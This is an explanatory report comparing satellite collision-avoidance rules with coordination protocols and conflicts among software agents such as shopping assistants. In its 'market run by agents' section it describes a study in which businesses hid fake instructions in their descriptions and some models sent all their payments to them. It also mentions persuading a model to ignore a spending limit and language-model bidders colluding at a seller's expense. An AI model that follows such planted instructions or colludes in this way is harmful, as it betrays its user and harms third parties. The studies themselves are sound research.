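SpaceX's latest half-yearly count was 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, compared with 148,696 and 144,404 in the previous two. The newer generation of Starlink satellites averaged about 46 manoeuvres each per year, and the older generation about 36.

These figures don't show how quickly orbits are becoming more dangerous, because the fleet has grown and SpaceX has become more cautious. In 2021 its threshold was 1 in 100,000, about 33 times higher than it is now. De Selding made the same objection to the 2025 figures in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, after SpaceX had lowered its threshold again. Kruczek cites an estimate by the astrophysicist Hugh Lewis that a less cautious threshold would have roughly halved the count in one recent six-month period.

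The ten satellites that Starlink avoided most often account for 13,541 of its manoeuvres, or 6.5% of the total. Five of them have Chinese operators and four belong to the Earth-imaging company Satellogic. SpaceX can't compare its count with those of other fleets because few other operators have to publish theirs.

### Public warning services

The United States is moving civilian warnings from the military to the Commerce Department, whose Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) began limited operation in 2024. Kruczek reports that in early 2026 TraCSS screened more than 8,000 spacecraft and had 17 organisations as pilot users. Oktenli reports that the number of pilot users had grown to 70 by August. TraCSS combines government and commercial tracking, so operators could use it to check any one company's data.

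The system's legal authority and funding have been less secure than its growth suggests. D'Amico and colleagues reported in September 2025 that a bill to authorise it fully was still a draft. According to TechSpot, space companies had warned two months earlier that reduced support for the system would endanger satellites and raise costs.

The EU runs its own warning service, which pools sensors from member states. ESA is developing a system called CREAM to automate the steps after a warning, including risk assessment, manoeuvre planning and coordination between operators. ESA's satellites now each need more than one avoidance manoeuvre a year on average. That is far fewer than Starlink's, but Kruczek considers it enough to make handling them by hand increasingly impractical.

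## Which satellite should move

No binding standard specifies which of two satellites should manoeuvre first, as the law firm CMS notes in *Navigating the Orbital Superhighway* (2026). The most detailed voluntary guidance is a table first published in 2023 by the Space Safety Coalition, a group that includes satellite operators, manufacturers and tracking companies.

### The coalition's table

The Space Safety Coalition's *Best Practices for the Sustainability of Space Operations* (2024) contains the latest version, and it sorts spacecraft into five categories. Non-manoeuvrable objects, such as dead satellites, cannot usefully change their orbits. Minimally manoeuvrable satellites can change their orbits only slightly, for example with a weak thruster or by turning to change their air drag. Manually manoeuvrable satellites can change course easily at short notice, but people make the decision.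 Automated satellites avoid collisions without waiting for human approval. The fifth category is crewed spacecraft.

Each cell below shows which spacecraft moves when the two types meet.

| | Non-manoeuvrable | Minimal | Manual | Automated | Crewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-manoeuvrable** | Neither can | Minimal | Manual | Automated | Crewed |
| **Minimal** | | The one in transit; otherwise they discuss it | Manual | Automated | Crewed* |
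| **Manual** | | | The one in transit; otherwise they discuss it | Automated | Crewed* |
| **Automated** | | | | Agreed in advance | Crewed* |
| **Crewed** | | | | | They discuss it |

*Unless the operators have another arrangement.

"In transit" means travelling to or from the orbit where a satellite does its work. In general, the spacecraft that can move more easily does so. Crewed spacecraft are an exception, because their operators often prefer to move them and keep control of the situation. Operators can agree to override any of these defaults.

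Suppose an operator is manually steering a new satellite up through the orbits of an automated fleet. The automated satellite has to move, even though the newcomer created the encounter, because the rule about transit applies only between satellites in the same category. AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), a guide that the American aerospace society produced with Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX, instead makes the satellite in transit nominally responsible by default and gives the operator already working there "greater say in which party maneuvers". Iridium has endorsed both documents. They are compatible if the operators talk first, but if they don't, each operator could rely on the document that favors it, and neither satellite would move.

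In the 2021 encounters between China's space station and Starlink satellites, the station moved, as it should have by the table's rules. The Starlink satellites should have held course unless the operators had agreed otherwise. But the coalition also advises an operator to move its own spacecraft if repeated attempts to reach the other operator fail. If neither can reach the other, both will move, and their manoeuvres may cancel out. It would be safer to keep the crewed spacecraft as the one that moves by default when contact fails.

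The third pair is two automated satellites from rival companies, both in their working orbits. The table gives no default for this pair, and the companies are supposed to have an agreement already. This gap is serious because automated satellites can change their plans faster than the usual warning services can report the changes.

### Other ways to choose

A fixed rule could cover such pairs. Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues simulated several in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, using 5,824 active satellites over one year and leaving out debris. Some rules always moved the lighter satellite, or always the heavier one. Others ranked satellites by type of owner, or always moved American satellites for foreign ones. Moving the lighter satellite used less fuel than moving the heavier one and spread the work more evenly among operators.

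The fuel result makes sense because, with the same kind of thruster, a 100-kilogram satellite needs a tenth as much fuel as a 1,000-kilogram one for the same change in speed. But the lighter satellite probably carries less fuel too, so it may lose just as much of its working life. The rule that saves the most fuel therefore doesn't necessarily preserve the most working life.

Borowitz and colleagues settled ties by making the satellite with the lower catalogue number move. These numbers are unique, like the aircraft addresses that settle ties in TCAS II. But older satellites generally have lower numbers, so the rule would favour companies that replace their satellites often.

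### What carries over from the sea

Dickey compared the COLREGs with the needs of satellite operators in 2023 and found that several of their principles could work in orbit.

| At sea | In orbit |
|---|---|
| Ships under power give way to less manoeuvrable types | More manoeuvrable satellites give way |
| Most vessels keep clear of those that are fishing | Satellites in transit give way to those at work |
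| Crews judge risk from visibility, traffic and the ship's abilities | Operators judge it from tracking quality, debris and the satellite's abilities |
| The stand-on ship must act if the other does not | The other satellite moves after a set time |
| Roles depend on the angle of approach | No direct equivalent |
| Ships signal with whistles and lights | Operators need contact lists and published plans |

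A fixed safe distance would not work in orbit. Two satellites a kilometre apart on the same orbit may never collide, while two travelling in opposite directions around a low orbit can be only 24 minutes from a collision when they are on opposite sides of the Earth. "Safe speed" also makes little sense, because a satellite's speed depends on its orbit. The COLREGs don't set a number for either term, which makes them easier to adapt than they might seem.

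Dickey sets aside the rules based on two-dimensional angles of approach because operators cannot look out and see the other satellite. But they can calculate the geometry, which could help break ties. Two circular orbits at the same height cross at two opposite points, and a satellite that would have the other on its right at one point would have it on its left at the other. A rule based on position might therefore divide the avoidance maneuvers fairly between two automated fleets, although it would need an additional rule for satellites that meet almost head-on or follow nearly the same path.

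Finding a satellite equivalent for ships' signals is harder because satellite operators usually communicate from the ground. In 2015 the satellite company Intelsat was unhappy with its attempts to resolve concerns about a Russian satellite near its own, so it published its planned manoeuvres online. Dickey suggests making such publication a standard fallback when direct contact fails. Satellites could also carry transponders that broadcast their positions, but these add cost, need radio spectrum and could reveal the positions of military satellites. The transponder rules for ships exempt warships and still work for other traffic.

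### A deadline after which the other satellite moves

Satellite operators find it harder than ships' crews to judge whether the other side is giving way, because they may not detect a manoeuvre for hours. Dickey therefore proposes a decision time. If the satellite that should move has not started by then, the other one moves.

The right deadline depends on how quickly each side can act and check the other's action. Suppose the stand-on operator needs 12 hours to plan and carry out a burn, and screening can take 8 hours to confirm the other satellite's new path. The deadline must then be at least 20 hours before the approach. If the stand-on operator needs 24 hours, the deadline must be at least 32 hours before.

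With an early deadline, operators act on less certain forecasts and make more manoeuvres that turn out to be unnecessary. A late deadline requires bigger burns, because shifting a satellite by a kilometre along its path takes a speed change of about 0.4 centimetres a second if it manoeuvres a day before the close approach, but about 3 centimetres a second if it manoeuvres three hours before.

The rule must also specify what the first satellite may do after the deadline. If it can still manoeuvre without notice, both satellites could move at once. The simplest solution is to swap their roles, so that the satellite that missed its turn must hold course.

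SpaceX already uses a version of this in its standing arrangements for satellites that cross Starlink's orbits. Those arrangements also cover cases where the other operator removes only part of the risk. The approach works well because Starlink satellites respond quickly. Two slower operators would have to set their deadline much earlier.

### The agreement between NASA and SpaceX

In January 2021, NASA and SpaceX signed a *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* that makes SpaceX responsible for steering its Starlink satellites away from NASA's spacecraft. NASA's spacecraft keep to their planned paths so that the two sides do not accidentally move into each other. The agreement also covers the International Space Station, which reverses the coalition's default for crewed spacecraft.

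NASA and SpaceX each agree to make reasonable efforts to share what the other needs. SpaceX provides predicted paths at least three times a day and reports satellites that can no longer manoeuvre. NASA provides its own predicted paths for screening, and contacts SpaceX if it needs to make an unscreened manoeuvre within 24 hours. In an emergency, NASA should give at least 8 hours' notice. SpaceX tells NASA the date and target orbit of a launch at least a week ahead and sends simulated deployment paths at least five days ahead, so that the two can choose a safe launch time.

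Under the agreement, if a Starlink satellite has a fault and cannot avoid a NASA spacecraft, NASA may have to move its spacecraft instead. Neither side pays the other. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice, and the agreement lasts at most ten years.

In *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, engineers from both organisations, judge the arrangement effective. But they acknowledge that it makes one side do all the avoiding and restricts when the other can change its plans. They doubt it would scale to several large automated fleets.

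The number of agreements is a problem too. Every pair of operators needs its own agreement, so *n* operators need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. Five operators need 10 agreements and 50 need 1,225. Borowitz and colleagues put the number of operators in 2023 at more than 650, which would mean at least 210,925 agreements.

That total overstates the practical problem, since many operators' satellites never come near each other and some cannot manoeuvre. But an operator that launches into a busy region may still need to negotiate with many others before it can use automation safely. In Astronomy's *Who has the right of way in space?* (2021), Jonathan McDowell calls bilateral agreements a start, but says an international "space traffic control" is needed in the long run.

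### Letting automated fleets claim the job

NASA and SpaceX have also tested a system that several fleets could share. NASA's Starling mission, a group of four automated satellites, operated near one of Starlink's orbital layers. Both fleets could change their plans at short notice, so even a rule that one fleet always gives way might fail if the other made a routine manoeuvre at the same time.

The team designed a computer hub to check each new path against the others within a minute. If the hub finds that two satellites will pass dangerously close, it alerts both operators and lists the approach on a shared board, where either can claim or refuse responsibility. Once one operator claims it, the other should avoid changing its own satellite's course. An operator might refuse because its satellite cannot move, too little time remains, or the operator considers the risk acceptable.

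Hejduk and colleagues first considered accepting only paths that created no danger, much as drone services do when they book airspace. But this would put the burden of moving on whichever operator submitted its path next. Operators that updated their paths often would have to move more, which would penalise them for making traffic safer.

They also rejected a central system that would decide who moves. It would need private information about every fleet and constant updates to reflect private agreements, and they thought it unrealistic to expect operators from different countries to accept its authority.

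Claiming responsibility helps prevent both satellites from moving, but it does not stop both operators from waiting. Suppose operator A must commit to a manoeuvre 24 hours before an approach and operator B only 12 hours before. If B waits, A has to claim responsibility every time or trust B to act later. Hejduk and colleagues expected the authorities that license satellites to issue guidance on sharing the work fairly.

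NASA's *What is Starling?* reports that the Starling satellites accepted responsibility and planned their manoeuvres autonomously in the test. This shows that the exchange can work between two cooperative operators. It is weaker evidence about commercial rivals, which each have more reason to wait for the other to move.

### Whether to make the rules binding

The AIAA guide, written by companies in the industry, argues that "unbending and static regulations" would soon be out of date and could lock in old technology, and it warns that countries could adopt conflicting rules. It leaves room for regulation as the industry matures, and SpaceX already wants US regulators to make all operators report on their fleets as it does. A company can therefore support compulsory reporting without supporting a compulsory rule on which satellite moves.

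Any such rule would burden some operators more than others. Under the coalition's table, operators with automated satellites would do most of the moving and use most of the fuel. The AIAA guide gives more influence to operators already in their working orbits, which favours large established fleets over newcomers that have to pass through them. SpaceX signed the AIAA guide but is not among the coalition's listed endorsers. Since Starlink already does most of the moving in its encounters, SpaceX might not use much more fuel under the coalition's table, but it would have less freedom to choose.

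Military secrecy is another obstacle. CMS, which favours compulsory coordination, says armed forces are unlikely to share precise orbits. A partial solution would be to make military satellites always give way, an option Borowitz and colleagues listed for other reasons. Other operators could then hold course without knowing the military satellite's plans. But they would have to trust it to move, and two secretive military operators would still need a way to decide whose satellite moves.

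European governments and companies have started with common requirements. The Brussels Times' *Civilian, military operators unite in EU space traffic management milestone* reports that 21 civilian operators from the EU and Norway and 14 military operators agreed on them after two years of work.

The United States is promoting information sharing. Its TraCSS warning service began opening accounts for foreign governments in 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *SSA Coordination in Focus at 69th Session of UN COPUOS*. US officials also hope that UN talks will make China more open about its satellites, Breaking Defense reports in *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026).

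China, Russia and the United States all supported creating a UN expert group on tracking and sharing information, according to GovConExec. In *SpaceX Starlink, China's SSST, Eutelsat OneWeb, Amazon Kuiper, SES O3b*, de Selding reports that a Shanghai satellite company and its Western competitors appeared to commit to round-the-clock hotlines and sharing data on satellite movements. But SpaceX still complains that Chinese and Russian operators often don't share predicted paths or contact details.

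The expert group belongs to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). Its *Draft recommendations of the Expert Group on Space Situational Awareness* (June 2026) would have operators voluntarily share contact details, predicted paths, planned manoeuvres, and their satellites' size and ability to move. The draft has no rule on which satellite should move. The group plans to finalise its recommendations during 2027.

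Even voluntary recommendations may take time. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space policy, reports that COPUOS failed to adopt its 2026 report by consensus and so had no agreed agenda for 2027. Italy, as chair, was to hold further talks aimed at reaching agreement in October.

Dickey points out that, apart from radio regulations, space diplomacy had not produced a new multilateral treaty with more than 20 signatories in nearly 50 years. Voluntary rules could still lead to binding ones, as voluntary UN principles led to the Outer Space Treaty. Countries or companies could also adopt rules among themselves and show that the rules work. But rival groups might adopt different rules, which Dickey warns could sometimes be worse than having none.

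## Software agents: identity, messages and conflicts over shared resources

Software agents often get no warning of a conflict, whereas two satellite operators can usually find out that their satellites are approaching each other. For example, two shopping assistants that want the same hotel room each exchange messages only with the hotel's booking system, so neither may detect the other until the room is taken.

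Their conflicts take several forms, and some are older than language models.

| Conflict | Example | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Double booking | Two assistants reserve the last room through two websites that have not yet compared records | Hypothetical for AI agents, though people know the problem well |
| Overloaded service | Automated programs take up so much of a site's capacity that it slows down for everyone | Partly: the Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that scrapers had driven a 50% rise in its multimedia traffic |
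| Deadlock | One assistant holds a flight and waits for a room, while another holds the room and waits for the flight | In tests with language models |
| Conflicting edits | Two programs keep undoing each other's changes | Yes, on Wikipedia |
| Runaway prices | Two sellers' programs each set a price based on the other's | Yes, on Amazon in 2011 |

In the Amazon case, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers asking millions of dollars for the textbook *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's program repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 price would pass $23 million in 52 rounds. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93. Each formula was reasonable on its own, and a price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb.

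In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often maintenance programs on Wikipedia reversed one another's edits. On the English site, each did so 105 times on average over ten years. Geiger and Halfaker re-examined the data the same year and found that most of these reversals were routine upkeep, such as updating links after an editor had moved a page. The number of reversals is therefore not a reliable measure of conflict between the programs.

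### One purchase, message by message

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to buy two concert seats for at most $150, then goes to bed. The ticket seller also uses an agent.

Ana's assistant first has to find the seller's agent, which it can do using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in April 2025. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, that more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and that Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps. The seller publishes an *agent card* at a fixed place on its website, listing what its agent can do and how to reach it. The assistant reads the card and uses the first connection method listed that it supports. If it supports none, the exchange ends.

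An impostor could also publish a convincing card, so the Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". Sellers have been able to sign their cards cryptographically since March.

The seller may also want to know whose agent is visiting. Meunier and Major (2026) describe a method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. The assistant signs its requests with a private key and includes the address of a page that lists the matching public key. The seller fetches the public key from that page and uses it to check the signature.

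A valid signature proves that someone with a key listed on that page signed the message. Meunier and Major stress that it does not prove who operates the agent, that the agent is benign or that anyone authorised the request. A signature may cover only the site's name, in which case anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

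Next, the assistant sends the seller's agent a message describing the seats it wants. The seller's agent can reject the task or accept it, and the assistant can then ask how the work is going. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* explains that neither agent needs access to the other's internal workings, so Ana's assistant doesn't have to reveal that it could pay $150.

Payment uses a separate protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires Ana to approve limits before she goes to bed, on a screen that runs ordinary code without a language model. She signs two *open mandates*, one limiting what the assistant may buy and the other what it may pay. Both name the assistant's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.

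The seller then sends a signed checkout that lists the seats and the price. The assistant signs a *closed mandate* of each kind, tied to that checkout by a code that won't match if anyone alters the checkout. The company that holds Ana's card details checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a payment credential. The seller checks the purchase mandate in the same way, takes the payment and returns a receipt.

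Ordinary code must do all this checking, even if a company uses a language model for everything else. This is sensible, because a seller might be able to persuade a language model to ignore a spending limit.

AP2 also bars the assistant from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one. This stops Ana's assistant from buying seats from two sellers at once. It wouldn't stop an assistant from reserving a table at every restaurant in town, since a free reservation needs no payment mandate.

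AP2 is much less established than A2A. In July, Lumar (2026), a company that tracks such standards, found only early pilots and no confirmed commercial use by outside companies. Work on the standard continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login.

### Who yields, who wins a tie and how to cancel

Suppose Ben's assistant wants the same two seats and has equally valid mandates. Both assistants pass every check, and none of A2A, AP2 or the signature method has a rule for which should yield. The seller decides, usually by giving the seats to whichever request reaches its database first.

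This works fairly well because the database accepts one request and refuses the other, so the seats never go to both buyers, though the result is arbitrary if the requests arrive almost together. Ships and satellites have no equivalent of this database, because nobody owns the stretch of water or the orbit where they meet. But the seller's rule rewards speed and cannot take account of which buyer needs the seats more or would happily accept others.

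Cancelling is harder. Under A2A, Ana's assistant can ask the seller's agent to cancel a task, but Oracle's *A2A Protocol* shows that the request fails if the task has already finished. Any refund then depends on the seller's policy. AP2's mandates and receipts would help prove what each side agreed to, but the specification doesn't include a procedure for settling disputes. Stone's *VCAP-AP2* (2026) proposes another layer that would check delivery, hold money in escrow and handle missed deadlines.

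The problem is harder if Ana also needs a train to the concert, because she has no use for the seats or the train ticket unless she gets both. Databases handle this kind of problem in two stages. Here, a coordinator would first ask every seller to hold its item. If they all agreed, it would tell them to confirm, and if any refused, it would tell the others to release their items. A2A and AP2 define no standard hold, so this works only if each seller happens to offer one. Another drawback is that Ben can't buy seats that Ana's assistant is holding while it looks for a train.

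### Whether an agent must identify itself

Signing requests is voluntary. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, are in a lawsuit over whether a website can require agents to identify themselves. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but the user's own browser makes every request to Amazon.

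Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome. According to the letter, Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon sued in November under the main US anti-hacking law, and in March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant off Amazon.

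In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that it was the user who accessed Amazon. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

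The ruling doesn't settle whether agents must identify themselves. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left Amazon free to enforce its terms as a contract. But IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that those terms address Amazon's users, not Perplexity. The customer may therefore be the one who breaks them.

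Amazon argues that it can't supervise agents or restrict harmful ones if it can't recognise them. Perplexity replies that its assistant works only for the user and therefore inherits the user's permissions, as PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Agents Crash Amazon’s Gate and Spark a Legal Showdown* reports. Both have money at stake, since Amazon runs its own shopping assistant.

Amazon has the better argument about traffic, because a site that can't tell agents from people can't set separate limits for agents or contact the owner of a faulty one. But a ship's transponder helps other ships avoid it, whereas an agent that identifies itself to Amazon may be shut out. Agents would have less reason to hide if sites could slow them down or block faulty ones but could not refuse them just for being agents. However, site owners would lose some control over who uses their computers. Eric Goldman, a law professor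 who comments on the case in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), thinks site owners need that control to fend off attacks but will also claim more of it than they should.

### Conventions among language models

Agents that meet often may develop conventions that no protocol contains. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 copies of a language model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

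The whole group nevertheless settled on one letter. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, and the oldest took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

A group could favour one letter even when its individual agents had no preference. In one test the only letters were Q and M, and a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose them about equally often. But after two failed matches, the second against a partner who chose M, an agent chose M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this pulled the group towards M. A developer who tested one agent alone, with no history, would not have detected this bias.

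Ashery and colleagues then added "committed" agents that always chose the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. In earlier experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Among language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% threshold was one committed agent in a group of 48. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

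Each group consisted of copies of a single model, the models are now old, and both letters were equally good for everyone. Agents from rival companies might be slower to agree, especially on a convention that favours some of them. But the low thresholds are worrying, because an owner can cheaply run thousands of copies of an agent that all insist on the same convention. Newer models may also settle on conventions for reasons their owners don't expect. Hayler and colleagues found that language-model agents rely heavily on the meanings of names in their environment when they try to coordinate.

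### A market run by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which up to 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an agent. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the food if it met the whole request, and nothing otherwise. If the average price of the dish is $11, a customer who pays $10 for it gains $12 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and loses $10 at one without.

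When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gains for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

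The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. At the low end of that range, GPT-4.1 chose the third offer 13% of the time. A business would therefore gain more by replying quickly than by improving its offer. If buyers and sellers both chose each other by speed, every owner would have to compete on speed. A market could weaken this incentive by collecting offers for a short time and delivering them together.

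Free text is also a risky way for agents to communicate. Some businesses in the simulation hid fake instructions in their descriptions, telling customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever followed these instructions, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to the manipulative business. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners don't have this problem because the messages they send each other can contain little more than "do not pass above".

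The simulation provides little evidence about clashes between buyers, because the researchers designed the requests so that an offer suited to one customer would not suit another. Under that design, Ana and Ben would never have wanted the same seats.

### Tests with a shared resource

Several 2026 studies use GovSim, a simulation in which agents compete directly. As *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes it, five agents privately take what they want from one renewable pool for up to 12 rounds, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5 units.

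Taking slightly too much each round can exhaust a shared pool. Suppose the pool starts at 100 units and what remains doubles after each round, up to 100. If five agents each take 10, 50 units remain and the pool refills completely. If each takes 12, the pool starts the second round at 80 and the third at 40, which is less than the 60 the agents want. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups of language models fail to preserve the pool, and research on similar games shows that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. A website that many agents query at once could fail similarly, though it would recover faster than a fishery.

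Deadlock has a simpler remedy. *DPBench* (2026) uses a classic puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, they all wait forever for the right one. The standard solution is to number the forks and have everyone pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. One philosopher then reaches in the opposite direction from the rest, so they can't all end up waiting for each other.

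Language models that acted simultaneously could deadlock, but a one-paragraph instruction with this rule reduced deadlocks to zero. When the philosophers took turns, four of the six agents tested never deadlocked even without the rule, although with so few runs their true deadlock rate could be as high as 16%.

The same rule would prevent the deadlock between the two assistants described earlier. If both had to reserve the flight before the room, the assistant that failed to get the flight would not be holding the room. But this works only if every owner's agent uses the same order, and nobody has published an order for everything that agents might reserve.

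Agents could also design a protocol for each new task. *TraceFix* (2026) tests this with 48 tasks in areas such as software development and manufacturing. A language model receives a description of the participants and resources and works out who locks what and when. A program called a model checker then searches the possible orders of events for deadlocks, two agents using the same resource at once, and messages that nobody reads. If it finds a fault, the language model can use the failing sequence to repair the protocol. This could catch mistakes that ordinary testing would miss, but it doesn't give a stranger's agent any reason to adopt the protocol.

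These tests also cover less than they appear to. In *Theory of Scene*, for example, all the agents run the same language model with identical instructions, except for one line that gives each a public role such as "Leader" or "Follower". Role names are a simple way to break a tie, but when two companies' agents meet, someone has to decide which agent gets which role.

Coordination can also harm people outside the group. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a market in which language models bid for a fixed resource and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. Suppose two identical bidders each value the whole resource at $100. At the selfish equilibrium, each bids $25 and gets half. If they agree to bid $1 each, which a competition authority would call collusion, they still get half each, but the seller receives $2 instead of $50.

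### Proposals for common infrastructure

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argue that agents need shared systems around them, much as online shopping needed secure web connections, because changing the agents themselves is not enough.

| Purpose | Examples proposed | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linking actions to an agent and its owner | Agent IDs, certificates | Signed requests and agent cards, which do not prove good behaviour |
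| Shaping how agents interact | Separate channels for agents, ways to make binding commitments | A2A for tasks and AP2 for payment limits, but no common rule for yielding |
| Detecting and undoing harm | Incident reports, rollback of an agent's actions | Receipts that can serve as evidence; refunds depend on the seller |

Standards groups have made the most progress on identity, probably because a site can use signatures even if no other site does, whereas a rule for yielding needs wide agreement before it helps anyone. In the IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an agent's owner publishes the agent's purpose and expected number of requests. This modest proposal could help sites plan for heavy load, as satellite operators use one another's predicted paths to plan. In both cases, owners who publish bad figures would make planning harder.

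Binding commitments are riskier. Ana's assistant could use one to promise to release a hold by midnight, but Hammond and colleagues warn that agents can also use them to make threats. In a standoff, the first agent to commit irrevocably to holding its course forces the other to give way, and if both commit at once, they collide.

A central coordinator would avoid much of this, but *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), a study of power grids, points out that owners may not want to reveal their aims. The same objection arises with satellites.

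### How far the comparison with traffic goes

Software has some advantages over ships. A ship that stops can drift onto rocks, but an assistant can pause for an hour, so stopping to ask its owner is often a safe response to doubt. Owners can also copy a tested agent exactly, so all the copies share its conventions and its flaws. However, copies can clash by making the same choice at the same moment, as two satellites might.

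Many mistakes are reversible too. Programmers use version control, which stores every earlier state of their code. If two coding agents change the same line, the system accepts the first change and makes the second agent resolve the conflict before its own change is accepted. Drone operators' shared index similarly rejects a flight plan based on outdated information. But if one agent renames a function while another, in a different file, writes new code that uses the old name, the system may accept both changes, and the program breaks. Testing can catch that, and someone can restore the old version. Other actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, and a refund won't get Ana into a concert that has already happened.

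Traffic rules also depend on there being few kinds of encounter. Under the COLREGs, there are only three for two ships under power in clear weather, because only the ships' positions and headings matter. Software agents can conflict over a seat, a sentence in a contract or a share of a power line, and a rule for one of these conflicts may make no sense for another. Rules for software will therefore probably have to be local, with each marketplace or shared file system having its own order for reserving resources and its own way to settle ties.

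Even a local rule needs identities that owners can't multiply or replace at will. Suppose a ticket seller settled ties in favour of the lowest ID number, as airliners' collision-avoidance systems do, and gave out the numbers at random. An owner who registered 99 agents against Ben's one would win 99 times in 100. The rule works for aircraft because each has a single official address. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an agent on the web from abandoning one identity and setting up another. They designed their method for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

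The seller could instead hold a draw among customers, identifying them by the signatures on their mandates. Ana would then have the same chance whether she sent one assistant or fifty. But the seller would have to make sure that fifty signatures did not all belong to one person, by checking identity documents or trusting a bank that has done so. Either way, Ana would give up some privacy.

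## Why an agent would keep to the rules, and how violations are detected

Registering extra agents is one way to profit from a shared rule at others' expense. A ship can do so more simply by ignoring its duty to give way and letting the other ship steer clear.

Under the COLREGs, the stand-on ship must act once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The one-encounter game instead assumed that the stand-on agent would hold its course to the end. A give-way agent that also held its course would then collide and lose 100, so the rule needed no enforcement.

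| Give-way agent | If the stand-on agent never moves | If the stand-on agent moves at the last moment |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | Loses 1 | Loses 1 |
| Holds course | Loses 100, and so does the other | Loses nothing, while the other loses 1 or more |

The stand-on agent may lose more than 1 because a late turn has to be sharper. The duty to make that turn still makes sense, since without it one inattentive crew could sink two ships, but it rewards a defector that could have given way.

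Defecting is still risky. If the stand-on agent fails to react one time in 50, the defector loses 2 on average, twice what it would lose by giving way. Defecting is better than giving way only if the failure rate is below 1 in 100, so an agent has more reason to defect against a dependable machine than against a tired officer.

### When defecting once costs more than it saves

Later losses may cancel what an agent gains by breaking the rule. If an agent has each role equally often, it loses an average of 0.5 per encounter by following the rule. If one defection makes everyone abandon the rule, the defector loses 1 in each later encounter, as it would if there had never been a rule. It avoids a loss of 1 today but loses an extra 0.5 in each later encounter, so two later encounters cancel the gain.

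Let δ be the chance, after each encounter, that there will be another. The expected number of later encounters is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Defecting fails to pay if

0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 2/3.

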